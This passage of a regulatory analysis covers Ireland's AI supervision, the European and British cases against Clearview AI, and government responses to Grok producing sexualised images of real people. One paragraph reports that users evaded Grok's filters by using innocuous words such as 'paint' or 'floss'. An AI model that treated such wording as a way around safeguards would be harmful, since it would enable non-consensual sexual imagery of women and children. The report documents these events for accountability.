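Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced three inquiries in 2025, which concerned a children's hospital, TikTok and X's use of Europeans' data to train AI, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). None concerned OpenAI. Ireland has issued no decision on the launch of ChatGPT in response to the files that Italy and other countries sent.

Ireland has supervised OpenAI's newer products instead. In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for users, in the EU. Before the launch, the Irish authority reviewed the company's assessment of the privacy risks and asked for a technical demonstration. It also got OpenAI to improve the information for users, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

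The Irish authority usually deals with AI by discussing products with companies before launch and trying to have problems fixed while the design can still change. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Data Protection Commission, 2026), published in September 2026, covers the authority's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025 and describes it as a voluntary "quasi-regulatory sandbox", separate from formal inquiries. Over those five years, officials dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the Data Protection Commission (2026) said when it released the report. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations.

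In 2025 the Irish authority recorded 352 supervision engagements with multinational technology companies, 57 per cent of which it started itself. AI accounts for a quarter of its engagement with organisations, and 79 per cent of that AI work concerns generative products, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

The September report concentrates on whether companies may rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, and whether they tell people enough about it. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) states that about 72 per cent of the supervision outcomes involved transparency. Some companies had reasons for saying little. A firm that uses AI to detect fraud, for example, may not want criminals to learn how it works. The authority replied that companies must inform people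 before processing their data and cannot make up for an omission afterwards.

A legal basis for training and clear information for users were also two of the main issues in the Italian decision. Italy and Ireland therefore have similar views of what the GDPR requires, but their verdicts differ in form, partly because of timing. The Garante judged a product that OpenAI had already released, while Irish supervisors usually see a product before release, when a recommendation may be enough. Timing does not explain why Ireland has published no verdict on ChatGPT's launch.

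Irish supervision can also produce firm promises. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several technology companies had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through AI agents and similar tools, and had agreed not to. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes such training as "not compliant with the GDPR". The Commission did not name the companies, so users cannot tell whether the services they use are covered. It said it would check that the companies kept their promises and take further action if necessary.

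This method leaves other countries with less influence than a formal case would. When a lead authority proposes a decision, other authorities can object, and the EDPB can settle the dispute. In 2021 such objections forced Ireland to raise its fine on WhatsApp to €225 million. Because a recommendation to a company is not a draft decision, the Garante cannot object to it in the same way. Ireland does consult other authorities about its supervision, but they have no vote.

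### Japan and South Korea

Two Asian regulators dealt with ChatGPT in 2023 more quickly and on a smaller scale. In June, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information without consent and to explain in Japanese how it uses personal data, but did not fine the company. In July, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or about $2,800, for not reporting the March breach within 24 hours. The breach had affected 687 users in South Korea.

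The Korean fine and one part of the Italian fine thus punished the same kind of failure in the same incident. South Korea's commission took four months, while the Garante took nineteen and lost in court. The Korean case was much narrower, since it concerned a missed deadline, and no other country's authority could claim it.

### Did the pressure work without the fine?

It is easy to argue that European enforcement failed, because the Court of Rome annulled its only final decision on the launch of ChatGPT, the most important AI launch so far. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), called the result a procedural defeat that amounts in practice to a defeat on the merits. Developers still have no European ruling on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training the early models. The Canadian authorities started more slowly and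 had fewer powers, but they published findings on that question.

The Cross-Border Data Forum also makes the opposite case, that within about a month the Italian ban changed a product with an enormous number of users, and that no fine did the same. This part of the argument is convincing, because the Garante listed the changes it wanted and OpenAI made several of them before ChatGPT returned. But ChatGPT went on using conversations for training unless users switched this off, a default that Quebec's authority later rejected. Opting out also did not undo past training.

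The Forum also credits the investigations across Europe with helping to persuade OpenAI to set up an establishment there. That is harder to accept, because OpenAI founded its Irish company six days before the Italian ban and before most of the other investigations began. An Irish establishment also clearly benefited OpenAI, since it gave the company one regulator instead of dozens and eventually defeated the fine.

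The information campaign is a better test of how long the pressure on OpenAI lasted. OpenAI made the changes required for ChatGPT to return to Italy. The campaign was due on 15 May 2023, more than two weeks after ChatGPT had returned, and the Garante later found that OpenAI had never run it. OpenAI contested that finding, and the court did not examine it. If the Garante was right, the ban was effective while it kept OpenAI out of Italy, but the order was not effective once the ban had ended. The Garante's 2024 decision also ordered a campaign, but that order lapsed with the rest of the decision.

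## Clearview AI: fines in Europe and a jurisdiction dispute in Britain

OpenAI changed ChatGPT in April 2023 because it wanted its Italian users back. Regulators have no such leverage over Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no office in Europe. Clearview told a British tribunal that it sells only to clients outside the UK and the EU. Between 2021 and 2024, privacy regulators in nine jurisdictions found that it had broken their laws. Five of them fined it, and none has announced a payment.

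### How the service works

The fullest public description of how Clearview collects photographs is in the British Upper Tribunal's decision in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview's programs copy photographs from public web pages, along with details such as captions, links and the names on social media profiles. They do not bypass passwords. Clearview's own crawler follows websites' instructions not to crawl them, but its contractors' crawlers do not.

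An algorithm then turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes its distinctive features, and the system stores similar vectors close together. An investigator uploads a picture of an unknown person and receives up to 120 similar photographs, with links to their source pages. The investigator decides whether they show the same person. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by about 75 million a day.

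Clearview's terms restrict the service to law enforcement and national security work. When Britain's regulator acted in 2022, the company had clients in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, among other countries. It had also looked for customers in places that later penalised it. A few British organisations tried the service between June 2019 and March 2020 and ran 721 searches. Canada's national police force once had a contract, but Clearview has not operated in Canada since July 2020, according to *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026).

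### Nine regulators, one finding

Like DeepSeek, Clearview had no lead authority in the EU. Privacy groups used this to file complaints in several countries at once, according to Euronews' *European privacy groups challenge facial scan firm Clearview* (2021).

| Authority | Date | Fine | What Clearview had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | January 2021 | None | Delete one complainant's face vector |
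| Canada (federal, Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta) | Joint report February 2021; provincial orders December 2021 | None | Stop offering the service there, stop collecting, delete |
| Australia | October 2021 | None | Stop collecting; delete within 90 days |
| Italy | February 2022, announced in March | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint an EU representative |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7,552,800 (€9 million) | Stop collecting, delete |
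| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete |
| France | Order December 2021; fine October 2022; further penalty May 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Stop collecting, delete |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete one complainant's data, appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more for not complying | Stop the violations |

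All nine found a breach, for similar reasons. A face vector is biometric data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than an ordinary photograph, and Clearview had not asked people for consent or told them what it was doing. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, also found that the company had failed to respect people's rights to see and delete their data and had never assessed the privacy risks. The Canadian regulators went further and held that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the data. By contrast, Alberta's office later accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate reason to collect personal data.

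The verdicts differ much more in their remedies. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million, the GDPR's maximum except for companies whose turnover is so large that 4 per cent of it exceeds that sum. Regulators in Hamburg and Austria could also have fined Clearview but did not. Each was handling one person's complaint, which helps to explain why they ordered Clearview to delete only that person's data. It does not explain the absence of a fine, because an authority may add one to any order, whether or not the case began with a complaint.

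France's data protection authority first ordered Clearview to stop collecting data and destroy what it had, according to the law firm Willkie (2022). It fined the company only after Clearview ignored the order. Italy's Garante fined Clearview in its first decision and also told it to appoint an EU representative as a contact for the public and regulators, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

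### Why the British fine fell from £17 million

In November 2021 Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, said she provisionally intended to fine Clearview just over £17 million, close to the British maximum of £17.5 million. *Facial recognition* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, recounts that her successor, John Edwards, set the fine at less than half the proposed amount six months later. The ICO converted the final sum from €9 million, which is 45 per cent of the €20 million that three EU authorities each imposed.

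Lawyers disagreed about why the regulator reduced the fine. According to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m* (2022), the ICO did so after considering some of Clearview's arguments. Travers Smith, another firm, thought those arguments had not affected the amount. It described the fine as "just below the mid-point" of the available range and pointed out that final British fines are often much lower than provisional ones.

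The second account fits the ICO's record better. Under Denham, the ICO cut a provisional £183 million fine on British Airways to £20 million, so the fall in Clearview's fine is weak evidence that Edwards softened its policy. British law requires the ICO to announce that it intends to fine a company and hear the company's response before it decides, so a provisional figure is closer to an opening position than to a verdict. The provisional £17 million should therefore not be compared with the final Italian or French fines.

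Clearview did not pay the reduced fine. Its lawyer, Lee Wolosky, welcomed the reduction but said the ICO had no jurisdiction over the company, according to Local Government Lawyer's *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*.

### The 2023 ruling: foreign police as clients

Clearview appealed in June 2022 to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears challenges to the ICO's decisions. The tribunal considered jurisdiction as a preliminary question, heard the parties in November 2022 and ruled on 17 October 2023.

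The GDPR covers a company outside Europe only if its activity passes two tests. The first, material scope, concerns the kind of activity and excludes any use of data in an activity "outside the scope of Union law". The second, territorial scope, concerns the connection with Europe, and covers a company with no establishment there if its processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Europe. The UK's version has equivalent rules, so the ICO had to win on both tests.

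The tribunal mostly agreed with the ICO on territorial scope. It reasoned that a description of behaviour needs a verb, so where people are, what they are doing and whom they are with all count, but their height or hair colour does not. Clearview's search results revealed behaviour, and police used them to track people down, so the tribunal found that the clients were monitoring behaviour. It did not think that Clearview itself monitored anyone, because sorting faces by vector is "an automated, mathematical exercise". But the clients could not do this monitoring without Clearview's database, and the tribunal considered that connection close enough to meet the territorial test.

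Clearview won on material scope. Its general counsel had testified that every client carried out law enforcement or national security functions, and the ICO had not challenged him. The tribunal reasoned that one government may not control the activities of another, so foreign police work falls outside EU law. It concluded that Clearview's processing fell outside too, so the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the deletion order. The weak point is that the tribunal explained why foreign governments are exempt, but not why a private supplier should be exempt too.

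### The 2025 reversal

On 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the First-tier Tribunal, reversed that ruling. They had to choose between three readings of the phrase "outside the scope of Union law". Clearview argued that it covers private firms whose processing is closely connected with the core functions of a foreign state. The ICO argued that it covers everything the EU has no power to regulate, which includes foreign states but not their suppliers. Privacy International, a charity intervening in the case, argued that it only marks the division of powers between the EU and its member states, which retain control over matters such as national security.

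The judges adopted the charity's reading. Clearview's barrister had compared the EU to a members' club, and they replied that it would be strange for a club's rules to deal with people who had never joined. Foreign states and their servants and agents still have immunity under international law, but Clearview did not claim to be a servant or agent of one. Such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with its argument on territorial scope that it was independent of its clients and could not know what they did with the results.

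Clearview's best argument was that the ICO would be indirectly regulating foreign states, since an order to Clearview would change a tool that their police use. This is true in practice, because if Clearview deleted every British face, a detective in Mexico City could no longer find one with the tool. But the judges saw no authority for giving immunity to an independent company selling a commercial service, and they noted that Clearview's barrister accepted that states could do their police work without the service. If Clearview were immune, any firm that supplies software to a foreign police force could claim the same exemption.

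The judges also gave "monitoring" a much wider meaning than the First-tier Tribunal had. They adopted the ICO barrister's example of a hotel that leaves a camera recording in its lobby. The hotel is monitoring people even if nobody ever watches the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. Similarly, Clearview gathers and sorts information so that clients can use it later. In evidence, Clearview's photographs of one man showed him with the same child over time, smoking, performing a particular song, carrying a handgun and in police mugshots. Clearview had collected these before any client searched for him. It objected that it sorts pictures by face, not by behaviour, but the judges answered that anyone who wants to monitor people would organise the files by person.

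The ruling on monitoring is the more debatable part of the judgment. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had suggested that merely collecting data about someone's behaviour might not be monitoring. The judges treated Clearview differently because its algorithms also analyse the data and because it sells the results for investigations. Their definition covers automated collection in anticipation of profiling by another company, so it could reach other foreign firms that index people's photographs or posts, depending on why they collect them. Developers that scrape the web to train chatbots could argue that they are not trying to build files on individuals.

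### The Court of Appeal

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December.

Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the issues as Privacy International described them to the court. Clearview denies that it monitors behaviour itself or that its processing is related to its clients' monitoring, and argues that services to foreign states are exempt in any case. The wide definition of monitoring is now crucial because, the charity argues, if the court agrees that Clearview itself monitors people, the appeal fails and the question of foreign clients does not arise.

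Clearview has also argued that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). In January 2022, Clearview estimated that only about 2 per cent of its images carried location data. If it cannot tell which faces belong to UK residents, it may have to delete far more images than an order limited to those residents would cover, or ignore the order.

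If Clearview loses, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal, which must decide whether the company broke the law and whether the fine was right. More than four and a half years after the fine, no British tribunal has considered either question. Litigation on this scale is also expensive. Six barristers from one set of chambers were due to appear in the Court of Appeal (Crane, 2026, *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial*). *London calling*, a blog post by the law firm Slaughter and May, linked the ICO's recent settlements with the companies Advanced and Capita to a wish to avoid appeals like this one.

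### A neglected argument, and the Canadian courts

The ICO's penalty notice relied partly on a trial of Clearview's service in Britain in 2019 and 2020, when the clients were not foreign. But the ICO left the trial out of its written and oral submissions on jurisdiction to the First-tier Tribunal, so the Upper Tribunal refused to fault that tribunal for ignoring it. Using the trial might have avoided the question of foreign governments, at least for those months. The argument might still have failed, because the GDPR also excludes police work by the authorities of its own territory, and Clearview could have tried to invoke that exclusion.

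Canadian courts did give weight to past sales. On 4 December 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the provincial commissioner's findings, as Mach reports. Clearview had argued that it is an American company and has not tried to sell in Canada since July 2020. The judges found a sufficient connection with the province because Clearview had marketed and sold its service in Alberta and had built its business so that it could not avoid collecting images of Albertans' faces. Earlier in 2026 the Court of Quebec and British Columbia's Court of Appeal also confirmed that provincial privacy law applied to the company.

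British and Canadian judges were thus answering different legal questions about the same database. Under Canada's looser test, the regulators could rely on the company's sales as well as its scraping, and nobody needed to define monitoring. Uncertainty about the Canadian cases may also have been one reason why British Columbia and Alberta had not issued orders against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The rulings have reduced that uncertainty, though Clearview may still seek a hearing in the Supreme Court of Canada.

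### Britain and Australia: shared evidence, different follow-through

The ICO investigated Clearview jointly with the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. The two offices shared evidence, but each decided under its own country's privacy law. Australia's commissioner ruled first, in October 2021, and found that Clearview had collected biometric data without consent and by unfair means. She ordered it to stop and to delete its Australian data. She could not impose a fine and would have had to ask a court for a civil penalty. The ICO could fine Clearview directly, and did so seven months later.

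Clearview challenged jurisdiction in both Australia and Britain. The main question under the Australian statute was whether a foreign company carried on business in Australia, and Clearview had given trials to Australian police. An Australian tribunal held in May 2023 that the statute applied, but five months later the First-tier Tribunal in London held that British law did not apply to Clearview. The evidence about how the service worked was largely the same in both cases, so the different results came from the legal tests and how the British judges applied theirs.

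Clearview withdrew its challenge to the Australian order in August 2023, which left the order final and in force. A year later the new privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, considered whether her office should spend more resources on a company that other regulators had already investigated, and announced that she would take no further action. The ICO had lost its first appeal and had far less to enforce, yet it continued to litigate over its power to make such an order. Neither regulator has confirmed that Clearview deleted anything.

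### Why Clearview could ignore the fines

The fines in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands, together with the French penalty for non-compliance, total €95.7 million, or almost €105 million with the British fine. In September 2024 Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The French case illustrates his point, because Clearview paid neither the original fine nor the penalty that followed. France's authority had threatened Clearview with €100,000 for each day that it failed to comply after a deadline, and the €5.2 million penalty equals 52 such days.

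An authority usually collects an unpaid fine by seizing the company's assets in the country, such as bank accounts, property or money that customers owe it. Clearview has no such assets in the EU. The authority would have to ask an American court for help, but American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' penalties, and state laws on foreign money judgments generally exclude fines. Requiring Clearview to appoint an EU representative does not solve the problem, because that also depends on the company's cooperation. Italy ordered it to appoint one in 2022, and Austria had to order the same in 2023.

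Low collection rates are not unusual. Ireland had received barely €20 million of about €4.5 billion in fines by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay its latest Irish* (2026). But an Irish fine becomes payable only after a court confirms it, and companies such as Google and Meta have large operations in Ireland, so they can delay payment but not refuse it as Clearview can.

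Clearview behaved differently when it was sued in its own country. In May 2022, the month of the British fine, it settled a case in Illinois with the American Civil Liberties Union and agreed not to sell its technology to most private businesses in the United States. It also blocked searches of photographs located in Illinois and stopped creating vectors from pictures with metadata that linked them to the state. The company was therefore able to restrict its database by territory, if imperfectly, when a court could compel it. In a separate class action, a federal judge approved a settlement in March 2025 that gave the people whose faces Clearview had collected a 23 per cent stake in the company.

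### Other ways to reach the company

One way European authorities have tried to get around the problem is to act against Clearview's customers. In February 2021 Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview, and in 2024 the Dutch authority warned that Dutch organisations using it would be breaking the law. This works because a police force cannot ignore its own country's regulator. It helps to keep the service out of Europe but does not remove Europeans from the database.

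Another option is to pursue the people who run the company. The Dutch data protection authority said in 2024 that it was investigating whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the privacy organisation noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. The GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and Austria has made some deliberate breaches of data protection law a crime. An executive who faced prosecution would have to consider the risk of travelling to Europe, which a fine does not create. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and it would be difficult to extradite an American for conduct that is largely legal in the United States.

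### Doctrine, sanctions and reach

The disagreement over jurisdiction came from legal doctrine. Regulators and courts in Canada and Australia needed only a business connection, while British judges had to interpret two provisions on scope and reached opposite conclusions in 2023 and 2025. The EU authorities did not disagree on doctrine, but their agreement is less secure than it looks. Clearview had little to lose by ignoring their decisions, and the Dutch authority said the company had not objected to its decision and so could not appeal. As a result, the hardest arguments about the GDPR's reach have gone mainly to British judges, who are now outside the EU legal system, and an EU court might still side with Clearview.

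Authorities that agreed on the breach chose different sanctions, ranging from no fine to €30.5 million. Canada and Australia are not comparable, because their regulators had no power to fine in 2021. The seven European authorities had that power but used it differently. Resources probably do not explain the difference, because Greece's small authority imposed as large a fine as Italy's and France's. The form of the case had some influence in Hamburg and Austria. Otherwise, the GDPR leaves the amount largely to each authority's judgment.

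These differences mattered less because regulators had limited power to enforce their decisions abroad. Clearview's database remains intact after both an Austrian finding without a fine and a Dutch fine of €30.5 million. The size of a fine is a poor guide to its effect on a company with no assets, customers or plans in the country that imposed it. Enforcement power explains the gap between Illinois and Europe, but not any differences among the European verdicts.

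## Grok's sexualised images: blocks within days, investigations lasting months

Clearview could ignore European regulators because it had no customers or assets in Europe. X has users almost everywhere, so governments had much more leverage when, at the end of 2025, people began using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people. Three Southeast Asian governments blocked Grok within about three weeks. Britain's Ofcom and the European Commission can both impose very large fines, but neither had reached even a provisional finding by early December 2026.

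### What users did with Grok

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) has the fullest chronology. In spring 2025 xAI let X users ask the @Grok account to create images and then to edit them. In July it introduced Grok Imagine, a model that better preserved a person's face in an altered photograph. On 23 and 24 December X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the platform, including pictures other people had posted.

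Users then asked Grok to undress women and children, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Some evaded the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". When someone tagged @Grok in a public thread, the altered picture appeared in that thread. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they had noticed the problem on 28 December. Three days later Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature soared, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

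On 8 January X limited image creation through @Grok to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it had extended its new filters that day to Grok's separate app and website. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that people could still make sexual content there in private.

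### How many images Grok made

Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X between 31 December and 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Conger and colleagues, reporters at The New York Times, ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women.

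The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images from a random sample of 20,000. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone could make that total about a fifth too high or too low.

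Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes all 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the campaign group used a broader definition. Australia's online safety regulator reviewed some early reports for possible child exploitation and found that they did not meet the legal threshold. Counting fewer images as child sexual abuse material would not help X much, because many countries also forbid sharing intimate images of adults without their consent.

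A third organisation, AI Forensics, found that more than half of the images it sampled from the last week of December showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen to close to 10 per cent, which suggests that X's first restrictions had some effect. X told the Canadian commissioner that it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images on its own app, so no one knows the total.

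### The responses in order

Most of the January dates come from *Tracking Regulator Responses to the Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026), and the dates of the Philippine block come from ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | France | Paris prosecutors say they will investigate after complaints from lawmakers |
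| 3 January | India | The IT ministry demands a report on what X has done to stop the images |
| 5 January | Britain | Ofcom asks X to explain itself by 9 January |
| 8 January | EU | The Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of the year |
| 10 January | Indonesia | The government blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia | The communications regulator blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Britain | Ofcom opens a formal investigation of X |
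| 14 January | California | The governor asks the state's attorney general to investigate xAI |
| 15 January | Canada | The federal privacy commissioner extends an inquiry into X and opens one into xAI |
| 16 January | Philippines | The government blocks Grok, and lifts the block on 21 January |
| By 25 January | Malaysia | The regulator lifts its block |
| 26 January | EU | The Commission opens a formal investigation of X |
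| 1 February | Indonesia | The government lets Grok return on conditions |
| 3 February | Britain | The ICO opens a privacy investigation of X and xAI |
| February | Ireland | The Data Protection Commission opens a privacy inquiry |
| 11 June | Canada | The privacy commissioner finds a breach |
| 14 October | Britain | Ofcom narrows its investigation |

### Why three governments could block Grok so quickly

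Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, attributes the blocks in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines to political incentives, concern for reputation and, above all, experience. All three governments had already blocked or restricted platforms over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, and had the legal powers and practical means to do the same to Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia are mostly Muslim and the Philippines is mostly Catholic, but Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation because other religious societies with similar problems did not block the chatbot.

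These governments also had to prove little before acting. Malaysia's regulator called its block a preventive measure while legal proceedings continued. It had already sent X notices, and it judged that the company was relying too heavily on user reports to find the images. It did not have to show that X had failed a legal duty to assess risks, as Ofcom and the Commission are trying to do.

The blocks also ended quickly, with fairly little public evidence to support lifting them. Malaysia restored access after meeting the company's representatives on 21 January, when it said it had confirmed new safeguards. In the Philippines, five days after the block began, a senior cybercrime official said his agency had checked xAI's safeguards and was satisfied. Indonesia waited three weeks and relied on a letter from X setting out its plans. A ministry official described the letter as "a basis for evaluation,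 not the end of supervision", according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

The Canadian inquiry gives some reason to doubt those assurances. In March, X told the Canadian commissioner that its measures had roughly halved Grok's violations, without saying what number had been halved. In June, the commissioner concluded that the companies had still not shown that their safeguards worked. The Southeast Asian officials may have run tests they did not publish, but judging by the public record, they accepted less proof than the amount Canada later found insufficient.

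It is also hard to say how much the blocks changed. X introduced its first restriction two days before Indonesia acted. Its broader restriction came four days after Indonesia's block, but by then Ofcom's case had been open for two days and the Commission was threatening action. Blocking also cuts off people who use a chatbot for ordinary purposes, and Trajano warns that it may push users towards workarounds or less regulated services.

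### Why Ofcom is taking longer

The Online Safety Act, the British law that Ofcom enforces, requires X to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it quickly. The Act does not make X liable for every illegal image on its platform, so Ofcom has to examine how X made its decisions and what its systems did, which takes much longer than finding examples of the images.

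Ofcom (2026) set out its procedure on 3 February. It collects evidence with legally binding requests and, if it believes X broke the law, issues a provisional decision with its reasons. X can then respond in full before Ofcom makes a final decision. Ofcom warned that such cases typically take months, and said a fair process would help ensure that its decisions "stick". The Rome court's annulment of the OpenAI fine shows why a regulator might worry about its decisions being overturned, though the mistake in that case was about which authority had the power to decide.

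In February and March, Ofcom's researchers also ran a behavioural audit of X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. This is slower than accepting a company's letter, but it gives the regulator independent evidence.

Ofcom cannot block a service itself, but it can ask a court to order internet providers to do so, including through an interim order. The court must be satisfied that the order is proportionate and would prevent significant harm in Britain. Ofcom said the law sets a high bar and that it would rarely use the power, because of the effect on freedom of expression. X's restrictions of 14 January would probably have made an application harder to win, since the power is meant for serious breaches that are continuing. So Ofcom could have moved faster, but it had much less freedom to act than an Indonesian minister.

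The Act also covers only part of Grok. X's duties apply when a user posts a Grok image on X, because other users can see it. An image made in the separate Grok app generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic or users can share it with each other there. Ofcom therefore said in February that it could not investigate how the app created illegal images. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI's age checks for pornography. The ICO's inquiry is wider, because data protection law covers xAI's use of people's photographs whether or not anyone posts the result.

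Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), records that the regulator had narrowed its case by October. It had discovered that accounts without age verification could sometimes see pornography on X that should have been age-gated, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom set aside its inquiry into X's duties to protect children from harmful content, making no finding. It continued its inquiry into illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and child sexual abuse material.

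Ofcom has not yet issued a provisional notice and has promised another update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), Reuters reported that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, though it is unclear who ran the tests behind that report.

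In May 2026 X also agreed with Ofcom to review reports of illegal hate and terrorist content more quickly, and it met the agreed targets in its first quarterly report. Ofcom treats these commitments as separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). Since Ofcom was willing to accept them, the length of the Grok investigation does not reflect a general refusal to settle with X.

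### The European Commission's case

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The law requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X sent the Commission a special risk report before adding Grok's new functions.

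Vergnolle found that none of the three risk reports X had published mentioned Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a closely related system. It is hard to treat Grok as another company's product for this purpose, since the images appeared in X's threads and a button on X's pictures led users to the tool. X may still dispute her argument because a different company runs the @Grok account.

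As in Britain, the Commission must first send the company preliminary findings and let it see the file and reply. It can then fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The process usually takes a long time. In a case against Meta over scam advertisements, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings only on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Grok case has been open for just over ten months.

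Vergnolle regards the Grok case as a test of the whole DSA. If the Commission cannot enforce the law over sexual images of children, the content most clearly illegal, she doubts that it can do so over disinformation or addictive design. This argument oversimplifies a little, because the legal question is whether X managed the risk properly, and that can be difficult to answer even when the images are plainly illegal. But one part of the case looks simpler than the Meta case. The Commission can establish from documents alone whether X assessed Grok before launch, so needing to gather evidence would be a weak excuse for taking more than two years.

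By March, Paris prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. Their case concerns intent, so it could succeed or fail whatever the Commission decides about risk assessment.

Two Irish regulators have also acted on related issues, though neither action decides whether X broke the law over the images. In September the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation into X's age checks and parental controls, according to The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026). Five weeks later Ofcom set aside its own inquiry into a similar problem because X had made changes. In November, after the Data Protection Commission objected, X stopped training AI models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had collected, according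 to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*.

### Canada's finding without an order

Dufresne, the Canadian commissioner, was the first of these regulators to complete a full investigation, which took just under five months. He asked whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's photographs to make sexualised deepfakes, and whether a reasonable person would consider that use appropriate.

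The companies argued that the user who types the request collects and uses the personal information, and that they were therefore not responsible for consent. They also called such use "personal" and "artistic", which would put it outside the federal statute. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of their business. Sexual images are sensitive, people who post holiday photographs don't expect them to be used this way, and the likely harm is serious, so the companies needed express consent, which they had no process for obtaining.

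On the second question, the commissioner accepted that an image tool serves a legitimate business purpose, but found that the harm of sexualised deepfakes clearly outweighed any benefit. He put much of the blame on poor planning. X had assessed the privacy risks of an older image model but did not update the assessment to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026. xAI never assessed the @Grok account separately because it considered the account just another way to reach the same tool. xAI overlooked the main difference, which was that @Grok published its images to everyone in the thread.

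Dufresne recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show its safeguards were sufficient. They refused, but agreed to an annual independent audit and quarterly reports with evidence of how well their safeguards work. He classified the complaint as well-founded and unresolved, although five weeks earlier he had accepted OpenAI's promises on ChatGPT as enough for a conditional resolution under the same statute.

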